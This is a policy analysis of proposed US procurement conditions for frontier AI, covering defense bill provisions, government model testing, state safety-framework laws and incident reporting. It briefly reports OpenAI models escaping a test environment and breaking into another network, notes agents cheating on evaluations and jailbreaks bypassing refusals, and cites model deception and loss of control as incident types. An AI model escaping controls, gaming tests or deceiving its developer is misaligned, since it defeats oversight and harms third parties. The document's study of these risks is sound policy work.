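Section 1635 of the Senate bill also contains a true purchasing ban, but it concerns software flaws. It would cover information technology contracts with companies that sell the technology to customers in a "country of concern", such as China, or have staff or operations there. Starting 270 days after the bill became law, the department could not sign or renew such a contract unless the company signed an agreement on disclosing security flaws. The company would have to tell the department about every flaw in the products the department bought before telling anyone else, and could not give advance notice to firms under the control of a country of concern. The secretary could waive the ban for a particular purchase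 by certifying to Congress in writing that the national interest required it.

This rule could cover a cloud company with an office in China when it resold a frontier model. The ban is much easier to apply than a safety review, because an official only has to check whether the company has signed the agreement. Section 1634, by contrast, has neither a ban nor a waiver, which suggests that the committee wanted information from AI developers but was not yet ready to exclude any of them for what they disclosed.

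Section 1654, titled "Biosecurity procurement requirements for covered artificial intelligence models", might come closer to a testing condition. But *Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill* (2026), from the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, describes the bill's biosecurity provision as requiring a strategy for testing the department's AI. A strategy alone would not prevent the department from contracting for an untested model.

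### Where the bills stand

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defense bill by 18 votes to 9 in June 2026. Gillibrand's office lists the bill's provision on notification of attempts to steal or compromise AI models among her successes, although she declined to support the bill because of its cost and its lack of limits on the war with Iran. On 23 July the Senate withdrew a motion to begin considering the bill (BillTrack50, 2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that by 15 October the full House had passed its own version, while the Senate's had not moved beyond committee.

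The House and Senate have to agree on one text, and negotiators can drop a section that appears in only one version. They could drop Section 1634 because Jackson's amendment, the most similar House provision, has no reporting requirement to combine with it. The sponsors could also try to pass the Banks–Gillibrand bill, but a standalone bill needs its own time on the Senate floor. The defense bill is still more likely to carry the proposal into law, since Congress passes one every year and has used it for AI before. LawAI, a legal think tank, lists physical and cybersecurity procurement requirements for AI systems among the notable provisions of the fiscal 2026 act.

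The table compares the 2026 proposals.

| Proposal | Companies covered | Condition | Form | Verifier | Sanction | Waiver | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation letter | Frontier developers with $100 million in yearly training compute or $500 million in AI revenue | Complete an evaluation and receive a greenlight | Eligibility condition | CAISI at least advises; final decision-maker not named | No federal contract | None stated | Recommendation of May 2026; not in OMB's or GSA's AI terms |
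| Senate defense bill, Section 1634 | Contractors with $100 million in Defense Department AI deals that spent $1 billion on AI research, or use a model from a developer that did | Disclose security practices, incidents and model risks | Disclosure with the bid, then certification every 90 days | None; contractors report on themselves | None stated | None stated | Reported by committee in June; no Senate passage by mid-October |
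| Gillibrand's June bill, Section 5 | Providers of models that the secretary designates as frontier | Report incidents within 72 hours or seven days | Performance clause | None; contractors report on themselves | None stated | None stated | Sent to committee in June; related provisions entered the Senate defense bill |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Companies with $100 million in Defense Department AI deals, with further conditions | Disclose practices and report incidents within 72 hours or seven days | Reporting rules and certification every 90 days | None reported | None reported | None reported | Proposed in the Senate; reported in October |
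| Senate defense bill, Section 1635 | Technology sellers with customers, staff or operations in a country of concern | Sign an agreement on disclosing software flaws | Eligibility condition | Defense Department, as party to the agreement | No new or renewed contract | Yes, case by case | Same as Section 1634 |
| House subcommittee draft | Unclear | Report AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Department-wide programme | An official the secretary names | None reported | None reported | Draft for the House defense bill |
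| Jackson amendment | Contractors that build, maintain or run AI for the Defense Department and have access to AI systems or technical information | Consider guidance on insider threats | Voluntary guidance | None | None | Not needed | Offered in June |

Only two of the proposals in the table would clearly bar a company from contracts, and only the Americans for Responsible Innovation letter would do so because of a model's dangers. None of the proposals uses an evaluation factor, which is a criterion for comparing bids. This is odd, because an agency could give bidders credit for early access or strong security for model weights without having to justify a minimum standard.

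### What companies are likely to object to

Contractors' complaints about GSA's clause in 2026 would also apply to several of these texts, some of them with more force. Nvidia had wanted a company's duties to depend on the data it handles. Section 1634 would instead require a reseller to report on a developer's hiring checks and internal security, which the reseller cannot inspect, and to certify every 90 days that the report was still complete. The section leaves the secretary to work out how contractors would get the information.

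Gillibrand's June bill would also give companies little of the clarity or lead time that PSC had asked GSA for. Its reporting clause would apply to contracts signed 30 days or more after enactment, but the department would have 90 days to issue guidance with examples of reportable incidents. A company could be bound for two months before it learned how the department interpreted "materially concerning model behavior".

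That term would be hard to apply even with guidance. Both the June bill and Section 1634 include a materially increased capability for cyber offense, and a developer could reasonably expect most new frontier models to have one. If every release triggered a report, officials would receive many notices and learn little from them. If each developer set its own threshold, the most cautious would report the most and might look the most dangerous. Section 1634 partly addresses this by letting the secretary vary the reporting requirements with a contract's sensitivity and a model's capabilities.

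Developers could also argue that the reports would create a security risk. The department would hold descriptions of how the largest AI companies protect their weights, and a foreign intelligence service would badly want those descriptions. Section 1634 requires procedures to protect trade secrets and information about vulnerabilities in incident notices, but their effectiveness would depend on the department's own security.

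Under Section 1635, if a seller must tell the Defense Department about a flaw before it tells anyone else, it may have to delay warning the outside company that wrote the faulty component and needs to fix it.

Some may prefer even these duties to direct regulation, because a company can turn down a defense deal. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes an example of direct regulation, a bill that would subject large frontier developers to audits.

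## Could contractors be made to submit models for government testing?

Five large developers already let the government test their models, under voluntary agreements with CAISI. A contract condition would extend this testing to other developers that want federal business, and the five could lose such business if they left the agreements or withheld a model. But CAISI is small and developers update their models often. Since June 2026 the administration has also been building a second review process, which is classified and led by a different agency.

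### What developers have agreed to

The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Each company agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, access to its major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

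On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda.

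The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do related research. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Some testing can take place in classified environments, and experts from other agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce. Any improvements developers make in response are voluntary. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

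CAISI has done this on very little money. A group of House members (2026) noted that it received $10 million of the $55 million that Congress gave NIST for AI research and measurement. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI's current budget at $11 million and the administration's request for fiscal 2027 at $28 million. If each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, $11 million would pay for 44 people and leave nothing for computing. In January, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

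CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the director's job after four days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. On 29 September, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department. NIST's page for the office is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, although NIST still uses the name CAISI in places.

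In March 2026, CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding with GSA to support USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI helps GSA develop ways to measure performance and security in agencies' real work, and the two will produce guidelines for assessing systems before deployment. An agency buying the hypothetical $20 million assistant could use those methods, but the memorandum does not oblige any developer to submit a model.

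### Executive Order 14409

Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that one plan officials were considering would require the Pentagon to safety-test models deployed to federal, state and local governments. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, does not include that requirement.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary process for models with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials, using a classified benchmark and a threshold that the government sets. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days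 before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer less. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The period ends when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does.

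Section 3(c) of the order provides that the section does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models, but it does not mention buying them. Tillipman argues that the government can therefore use procurement to apply the compulsion that the section does not authorise, starting with a scoring advantage that she calls a discriminator. She also notes that the NSA's director can designate a model without a request from its developer.

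### A secret framework and two interrupted releases

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August, the White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then reported that only participating companies would get the details. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and suggested edits in July, according to Gioino's *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the companies privy to the framework.

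In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and 27 other groups asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that some parts might need to stay confidential, but warned that sharing it only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. An agency could hardly make participation a condition of award while that is so, because its solicitation has to tell bidders what they will be judged on, and developers without access to the framework could not find out what participation involves.

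CAISI's reporting also became less open. A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted that the instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The halt was either partial or temporary, since NIST lists a later assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June.

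The government meanwhile interrupted two releases before the new framework existed. Five Democratic senators described both cases in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after talks with the administration.

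The senators complained that companies and customers could not predict when the government would restrict a model or on what grounds. A contract condition could at least put the grounds in writing before anyone bids. The sanction would also be milder, because a developer that did not comply would lose only federal sales of the model.

### Access or a pass mark

An access condition would leave the agency to decide what to do with the findings. The developer might still fix a weakness that testers found. An agency that learned of a serious problem could choose another product or, under GSA's new clause, suspend its use of the model.

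Requiring models to pass a test would need a passing threshold, and the order's benchmark would be a poor one. It measures a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, and the same skills help defenders find and repair flaws. Section 2 of the order directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help agencies, state authorities and operators such as rural hospitals obtain covered frontier models where appropriate. If agencies could not buy covered models, they would lose the tools that Section 2 is meant to help them obtain. Tillipman describes the designation as a risk label and warns against treating it as a seal of approval.

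A pass mark makes more sense for safeguards. Testers could check whether the version on sale refuses to help an attacker, and how much effort it takes to get round the refusal. Even this is hard to turn into a rule, because testers can probably find some jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's refusals, in most models. The security concern behind the June order to Anthropic was reportedly about a narrow jailbreak. The senators asked how officials would distinguish isolated jailbreaks and fixable vulnerabilities from capabilities that create unacceptable risk. Until the government answers that publicly, it can defend requiring contractors to give access much more easily than requiring them to pass, as ARI's proposed "greenlight" would.

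### What the clause would have to specify

For the $20 million assistant, the reseller would have to offer a model for which CAISI has confirmed the developer's cooperation.

A full government test makes sense when a model is newly trained, makes a large gain in dangerous capabilities, has weaker safeguards than before, or gets new tools that let it act on other systems. Small updates could go through a short check. Testers should measure each gain against the last fully tested version. Otherwise a developer could make a large change in small steps and never trigger a full test.

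Testers need the product as sold, to see whether its safeguards work, and a version with reduced safeguards, to see what happens if they fail. They also need enough computing power, the software tools customers will use with the model, and the developer's own test results. In most cases the model can stay on the developer's servers. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors, so the government should copy the weights only when a classified test requires it.

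Without a deadline for testing, a backlog at CAISI could exclude a developer that had done everything asked of it. One solution is to treat the condition as met if the developer gave full access but the testers missed the deadline. Agencies would then sometimes buy models that had not been fully tested, and the confirmation they receive should state this.

The developer and cleared government officials would get the full test report. The contracting officer would get a short record listing the model version, the test dates, the risks tested and any finding that affects the planned use. The public could see the methods and a list of tested models without learning how to defeat a particular safeguard.

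**How a developer can appeal.** A developer could not rely on the order to appeal, because under section 5(c) it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The senators' letter lists what a fair process might include, such as notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, protection for business secrets, deadlines and reconsideration. A contract clause could provide all of these. An access condition would leave less to appeal, because the main dispute would be whether the developer had handed over what the clause required.

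### Testing a model that changes every six weeks

Suppose the assistant's developer releases a new version every 42 days, a full test takes 30 days, and the agency cannot use a version until the test is finished. The public gets each version immediately.

| Day | Developer | Testers | Agency's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Releases version 1 and submits it | Begin testing version 1 | Stays on the previous version |
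| 30 | Works on version 2 | Finish version 1 | Moves to version 1 |
| 42 | Releases version 2 and submits it | Begin testing version 2 | Stays on version 1 |
| 72 | Works on version 3 | Finish version 2 | Moves to version 2 |
| 84 | Releases version 3 and submits it | Begin testing version 3 | Stays on version 2 |

The agency is one version behind the public for 30 of every 42 days, or 71% of the time. This may hardly matter for drafting letters. It matters more if the new version fixes a security flaw, so the clause should let urgent updates go live at once and have testers examine them afterwards.

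The developer could avoid the delay by submitting each version 30 days before release. It would then have to submit version 2 on day 12 and either stop changing it or release something different from what the testers examined.

An appeal could also end after the disputed version has been replaced. If an appeal takes 25 days, a dispute over version 1 that begins on day 30 ends on day 55, almost two weeks after version 2 has replaced it. The agency would need to stay on the older version in the meantime, and the ruling would have to apply to later versions with the same feature.

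At this pace, one developer produces almost nine versions a year and five developers produce about 43, even if each has only one line of models. Testing them all would require nearly twice CAISI's average rate between August 2024 and May 2026. If one version in four got the full 30 days and the other three got a five-day check, each developer would need 45 days of testing in every 168, down from 120, and the agency would use an older version 27% of the time.

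### Who should run the tests

Short checks would not solve the capacity problem if many more developers had to take part, and a condition that CAISI could not administer would soon become a formality. More funding would help, as would sharing results across agencies so that a model did not have to repeat the same test for each purchase. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and Defense Department contracts, and do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The paper acknowledges that another assessor would add time and cost, and the extra time would be hard to fit into a 30-day window.

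It also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Its remedy would leave the final decision with cleared agencies. Tillipman proposes a larger change, in which CAISI would publish a common method, accredit independent testers to apply it in secure facilities, and confine the classified details about threats to annexes. The NSA would contribute those annexes but would no longer control the designation.

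Her plan suits contracts better than the current process does. She accepts that the test questions, attack methods and scoring details must stay secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them. But bidders could read the standard, and a losing bidder could argue that the agency had misapplied it. Under the present order, she points out, a company could challenge the visible terms of a solicitation but not the classified benchmark behind them. Accredited testers would also ease the staff shortage. Someone would still have to check their work, though, and a tester that developers chose and paid might be reluctant to report bad results.

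Tillipman acknowledges that CAISI lacks the resources and statutory backing for this role. A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would write CAISI into law and have it oversee outside audits, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Industry may prefer to keep testing voluntary. A software trade group quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* welcomed CAISI's role in bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis".

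### What the tests could miss

Even a well-funded tester can miss a danger. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing systems. CAISI's research blog has discussed cheating in evaluations of AI agents, where a good score may reflect a shortcut instead of the ability testers meant to measure.

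The order's narrow scope is a separate weakness. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) observes that the order is, on its face, a cybersecurity measure. The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could fall below the NSA's threshold and still give useful help to someone making a biological weapon. CAISI's remit includes biosecurity and chemical weapons, which is another reason to base a contract condition on its tests.

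A right to examine models shortly before release may also come too late to prevent some failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. Such a right might not have covered the models involved, and it would not have changed how the company ran its own tests. Incident reporting and security conditions are better suited to that kind of failure.

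These gaps weaken the case for requiring models to pass a test more than the case for requiring contractors to give the government access for testing. An agency that treats a pass as proof of safety may relax its own checks, which will leave it worse off if the test was poor. Access gives the government information it would otherwise lack, including from tests after release, provided the record states plainly what the testers did not examine.

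### Testing a company that the government is fighting

A developer might reasonably doubt that a government it is facing in court would test its models fairly. By June 2026, Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon had led to a supply-chain risk designation and a government-wide order to stop using its technology, although a court had temporarily blocked both. The NSA, whose director decides which models are covered, is part of the Defense Department. CAISI may not be neutral either, because it belongs to the department that made Anthropic cut off its models that same month.

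ARI suggests that reviewers step aside when their agency is in a dispute with the developer. That would be difficult here, because if both departments withdrew, the government would lose its main testers. Independent testers using a published method would be a better protection, because a company could compare its treatment with that of its competitors. The clause could also forbid officials from using information from testing in lawsuits or contract negotiations, and send appeals to people outside the agency involved.

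An access condition limits the damage that a biased tester can do, because the developer would not automatically lose the contract after an unfavourable report. The government would still have leverage over the developer, however. The senators asked what legal authority officials rely on when they request changes to a model, including when they raise the prospect of export controls if the company refuses. A developer that feared such a penalty might agree to changes that no contract required, so the clause should make testers put every request in writing and state whether it is a condition of the sale.

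## What would a required safety framework have to contain?

Almost any frontier developer could comply with a contract that required only that "the contractor shall publish a safety framework". A developer that alone writes and revises its framework can publish a vague one, or weaken a demanding one and follow the weaker version. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* asserts that in the past two years the three leading developers have all retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them, with no outside standard to stop them. ARI gives no examples there, so the claim is hard to assess, but a clause that leaves the terms to the developer would permit such changes.

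### What the state laws require

Three states have passed laws on safety frameworks, and a federal clause could borrow from them. California's *SB 53* (2025) covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of unreleased weights. The law does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that an earlier draft prescribed no particular standards for developers' plans, and the final text doesn't either.

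New York's list of topics is the same, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' frameworks identical. But the wording differs in one respect. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the New York State Assembly's version of the RAISE Act rewrite, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, which gives the state a better argument against a vague framework. The state can also write further rules on reporting and publication. It can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a developer breaks its own framework. Developers' duties begin on 1 January 2027.

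The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frameworks on the same topics from January 2028, along with a yearly independent audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the audit makes the act go significantly further than the other two states' laws. Enforcement in California instead depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

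The most detailed alternative is ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the August 2026 blueprint for a federal law. Under it, a regulator would set minimum standards for every covered developer's framework.

| Element | California, New York and Illinois | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; escape from control | Those weapons plus explosives; offensive cyber capability; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; autonomy |
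| Test methods | Developer describes how it assesses capabilities | Developer also explains why its methods are sufficient |
| Capability thresholds | Developer sets its own | Stated as model behaviour or test results, subject to federal minimums |
| Required protections | Developer describes its own | Must meet federal minimums |
| Internal use | Covered, with regular summaries to the state | Covered by the same standards as public release |
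| Conditions for stopping | Developer describes how it reviews risks before deployment | Framework must state them |
| Named officer | Not required, though Illinois auditors examine the role of senior staff | Required |
| Change control | Developer publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days | No change may lower the level of safety |
| Outside review | Developer describes its use of third parties; Illinois adds a yearly audit | Government examines both the framework and the developer's conduct |

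Accepting a state-law framework as is would leave some gaps. All three laws exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so a framework could omit what might go wrong when an agency uses the model as intended. The laws also apply only to models above the computing threshold, which ARI calls an imperfect measure of capability. And developers may redact the published version to protect trade secrets or security. For the hypothetical $20 million assistant, the clause should name the model being sold, cover the agency's planned use and let cleared officials read the full framework.

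Drafters could also draw on the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its safety chapter covers testing, reducing severe risks, incident reporting, and cyber and physical security. Georgetown University's CSET describes the chapter as a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. Developers may meet the underlying law in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information or access to a model, or order a recall. A federal clause could copy the code's contents, but a contracting officer would not have the Commission's powers.

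A drafter who wants more specific headings could start with the model framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models. The framework has separate entries for the qualifications and resources of testing teams, the decision on whether a risk is acceptable, and the expected time until models reach a higher risk tier. The last entry would help an agency plan for option years by showing whether the assistant was likely to need stronger protections before the contract ended.

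### Compliance and adequacy

ARI's blueprint distinguishes two questions that an outside reviewer might answer: whether the developer follows its published framework (compliance) and whether that framework meets the federal minimum (adequacy). If a framework promises one afternoon of testing before each release, a developer that tests for one afternoon complies, however dangerous the model is.

Illinois auditors will check compliance with access to unredacted material, and they must assess the developer's internal controls, but the law gives them no standard for deciding that a threshold is too high. The Institute for Security and Technology raises a similar objection to OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal rules, under which an audit would test whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions justified. The institute suggests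 that companies file a full confidential version of the report with a regulator and that someone rule on disputed redactions.

Under ARI's plan, the government would at first review both compliance and adequacy. Accredited private firms could later take over much of the compliance work, but only the government would judge adequacy, because that judgment shapes future standards. ARI wants examiners to test a company's models, which can reveal that the developer did nothing after a model crossed a threshold, and to inspect the company itself, which can reveal that the developer never tested for the threshold.

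The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would treat compliance and adequacy separately. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed private organisation to assess whether their frameworks are adequate and report at least every six months.

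The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would be hard to apply consistently, because an assessor would have to estimate the chance of a disaster and compare it with benefits such as faster medical research. A developer that expected enormous benefits could also use them to justify a large risk.

A contracting officer is poorly placed to judge either compliance or adequacy. For compliance, the officer could accept Illinois audit reports once they exist, which would spare the developer a second audit. For adequacy, the officer would need a standard from CAISI or another technical body. Without one, each agency would have to write its own, and one department might reject a framework that another accepts.

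### A weak clause and a strong one

A weak clause for the assistant might read: "The contractor shall ensure that the model's developer publishes a safety framework and complies with it."

A strong clause might read:

1. The framework attached to this contract covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research and loss of control, including risks from the developer's internal use of its models.
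2. For each risk, the framework states the tests, the result that triggers added protections, what those protections are, and the result at which the developer will stop development or withhold the model.
3. A named officer of the developer is responsible for the framework and confirms every six months that the developer follows it.
4. The developer gives the contracting officer 30 days' notice before it raises a threshold or removes a protection. The change does not apply to the model supplied under this contract unless an assessor acceptable to CAISI finds that it does not reduce safety.
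5. An independent assessor reviews the developer's compliance each year, with access to unredacted records.
6. If the developer breaks these terms, the agency may keep the previous version of the model, suspend its use or terminate the contract for default.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to apply extra safeguards to any model that completes at least 50 of 100 cyberattack tasks. Four months after the contract is awarded, a new version of its model completes 58. The developer doesn't want to delay the release, so it raises the threshold to 70.

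Under the weak clause, the developer publishes the new framework and complies with it. California's law would require it to publish its reasons, but it could wait up to 30 days after the change. An auditor who checked the release against the new framework would find no breach. The agency might move the assistant to the new version without knowing that the old framework would have required more protection.

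Under the strong clause, the agency learns of the change in advance, and the new version cannot run the assistant without the extra safeguards. The developer can still argue for the change to the assessor. For example, it may argue that many of the tasks rely on software flaws that defenders have since repaired, so a score of 58 means less than it once did. If the assessor agrees, the change goes ahead.

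Even under the strong clause, the developer's other customers may receive the new version with weaker safeguards. And if the developer had set the threshold at 70 from the start, the clause would have preserved it. An agency therefore also needs an adequacy standard, because change control only stops a framework from getting worse during the contract and can't deal with one that was poor when the agency signed.

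### How much to fix in advance

The main argument for flexible frameworks is that nobody yet knows what numbers to require. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to begin with structured transparency and gather the evidence that later regulation will need, without freezing the technology. A fixed test could become obsolete within a year, and developers might train models to do well on it while neglecting dangers it didn't measure. A company that found a better method would also have to persuade the government before using it.

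Supporters of fixed minimums reply that flexibility leaves the final decision to the companies that would gain most from weak rules. A careful developer also bears costs that a careless rival avoids, and an agency that gives both equal credit for "having a framework" does not correct this. ARI would update the minimums regularly, drawing on what developers have already shown to be feasible but without treating current industry practice as the limit. Technical requirements could loosen as safety research improved, provided the public remained at least as safe.

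Contracts should set the framework's contents and process now and leave most of the numbers for later. An agency can already require a framework that covers biological weapons, names an officer and states when development stops, and it can require the developer to give notice before weakening that framework. It can do this without knowing the ideal cyber threshold. Minimum thresholds could be added one risk at a time, as CAISI develops tests that it can defend to a losing bidder.

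### What counts as an incident

The three state laws use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It includes theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, but only if someone is killed or injured. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define using a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

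If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have nothing to report under that part of the definition until the theft hurt someone. The *FRONTIER Act* removes the injury requirement for both stolen weights and loss of control.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. This incident would probably fall outside the state definition unless it had caused injury or enormous damage, or the models had deceived OpenAI. But it would probably count as loss of control under the House bill. OpenAI's own proposal for federal rules covers incidents "involving deployed models", so it could exclude failures during internal testing. The state laws cover internal use if the incident is severe enough.

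None of the three state laws specifically requires developers to report near misses. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the EU code requires a developer's report of a serious incident to include any failure of its safeguards and related patterns, such as data on near misses, but that report comes only after a serious incident has happened. A contract could instead require a short quarterly summary of near misses and reserve urgent reports for actual theft, unauthorised access to outside systems, failed safeguards and loss of control.

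Companies will report near misses more willingly if they won't lose the next contract for doing so. For its separate filings on the automation of AI research, ARI's blueprint has a useful rule that no developer faces a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. A contract could adopt the same rule and still let the agency act on the underlying failure.

### Who hears about it, and when

The state laws require developers to report incidents to state officials, not to customers. Those officials can choose whether to pass a report to the federal government, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. The agency using the assistant could therefore learn about a serious incident from the news. A federal clause should make the developer notify the contracting officer and CAISI directly. If the notice went through the reseller, the deadline might not start until the developer chose to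 tell the reseller.

The deadlines vary widely. The EU figures below come from ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

| Law, proposal or clause | What triggers a report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York | Same definition | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
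| Illinois | Same definition | State emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | Broader definition, without the injury requirement for theft or loss of control | Commerce Department | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | EU AI Office | 15 days |
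| ARI's blueprint | Safety incidents, without a detailed definition | Federal government | "Promptly" |
| Senate defense bill, Section 1634 | Acute national security risk | Secretary of defense | 72 hours |
| Gillibrand's June bill and the Banks–Gillibrand bill | Stolen weights and similar incidents; worrying model behaviour | Defense Department | 72 hours; seven days |
| GSA's clause | Material violation of the clause; weaker guardrails | Contracting officer | 72 hours; seven days |

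The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act also set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. ARI's blueprint has a deadline of four business days, but it covers major changes in how far a developer has automated its AI research, not incidents.

When the reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. In Illinois and under the House bill, the 72 hours begin once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait for a full investigation. New York's text also mentions a formal determination as a starting point, which a developer might use to argue for more time. Three days is enough for a short first report, and the state laws let developers amend it later. California's 15 days would be too long for an agency whose staff were still using the affected model.

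A federal rule could also reduce duplicate paperwork. All three states let a developer meet state incident-reporting duties by following a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would also require equivalent outside audits. A FAR rule with a broad definition and a 72-hour deadline might qualify, but a term that one agency negotiated in one contract probably would not.

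Defining a reportable incident will still cause the most trouble. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition four years later. Agencies can settle the definition faster in a contract by listing examples and letting the contracting officer answer questions about borderline cases. The contract also has to cover open-weight models, whose developers cannot observe what happens on other people's computers. If the assistant ran on such a model, the reseller or the agency would have to watch for incidents and report them.

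## Could defense cybersecurity certification protect model weights?

The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) would currently do little to protect a frontier model's weights. It covers information that contractors receive from the government or create for it, but developers usually train commercial models with their own money and data. In December 2025, Congress told the department to build security rules for AI, including model weights, on top of CMMC. Seven months later, the department suspended the outside assessments that would have checked contractors' claims about their security.

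### How CMMC works

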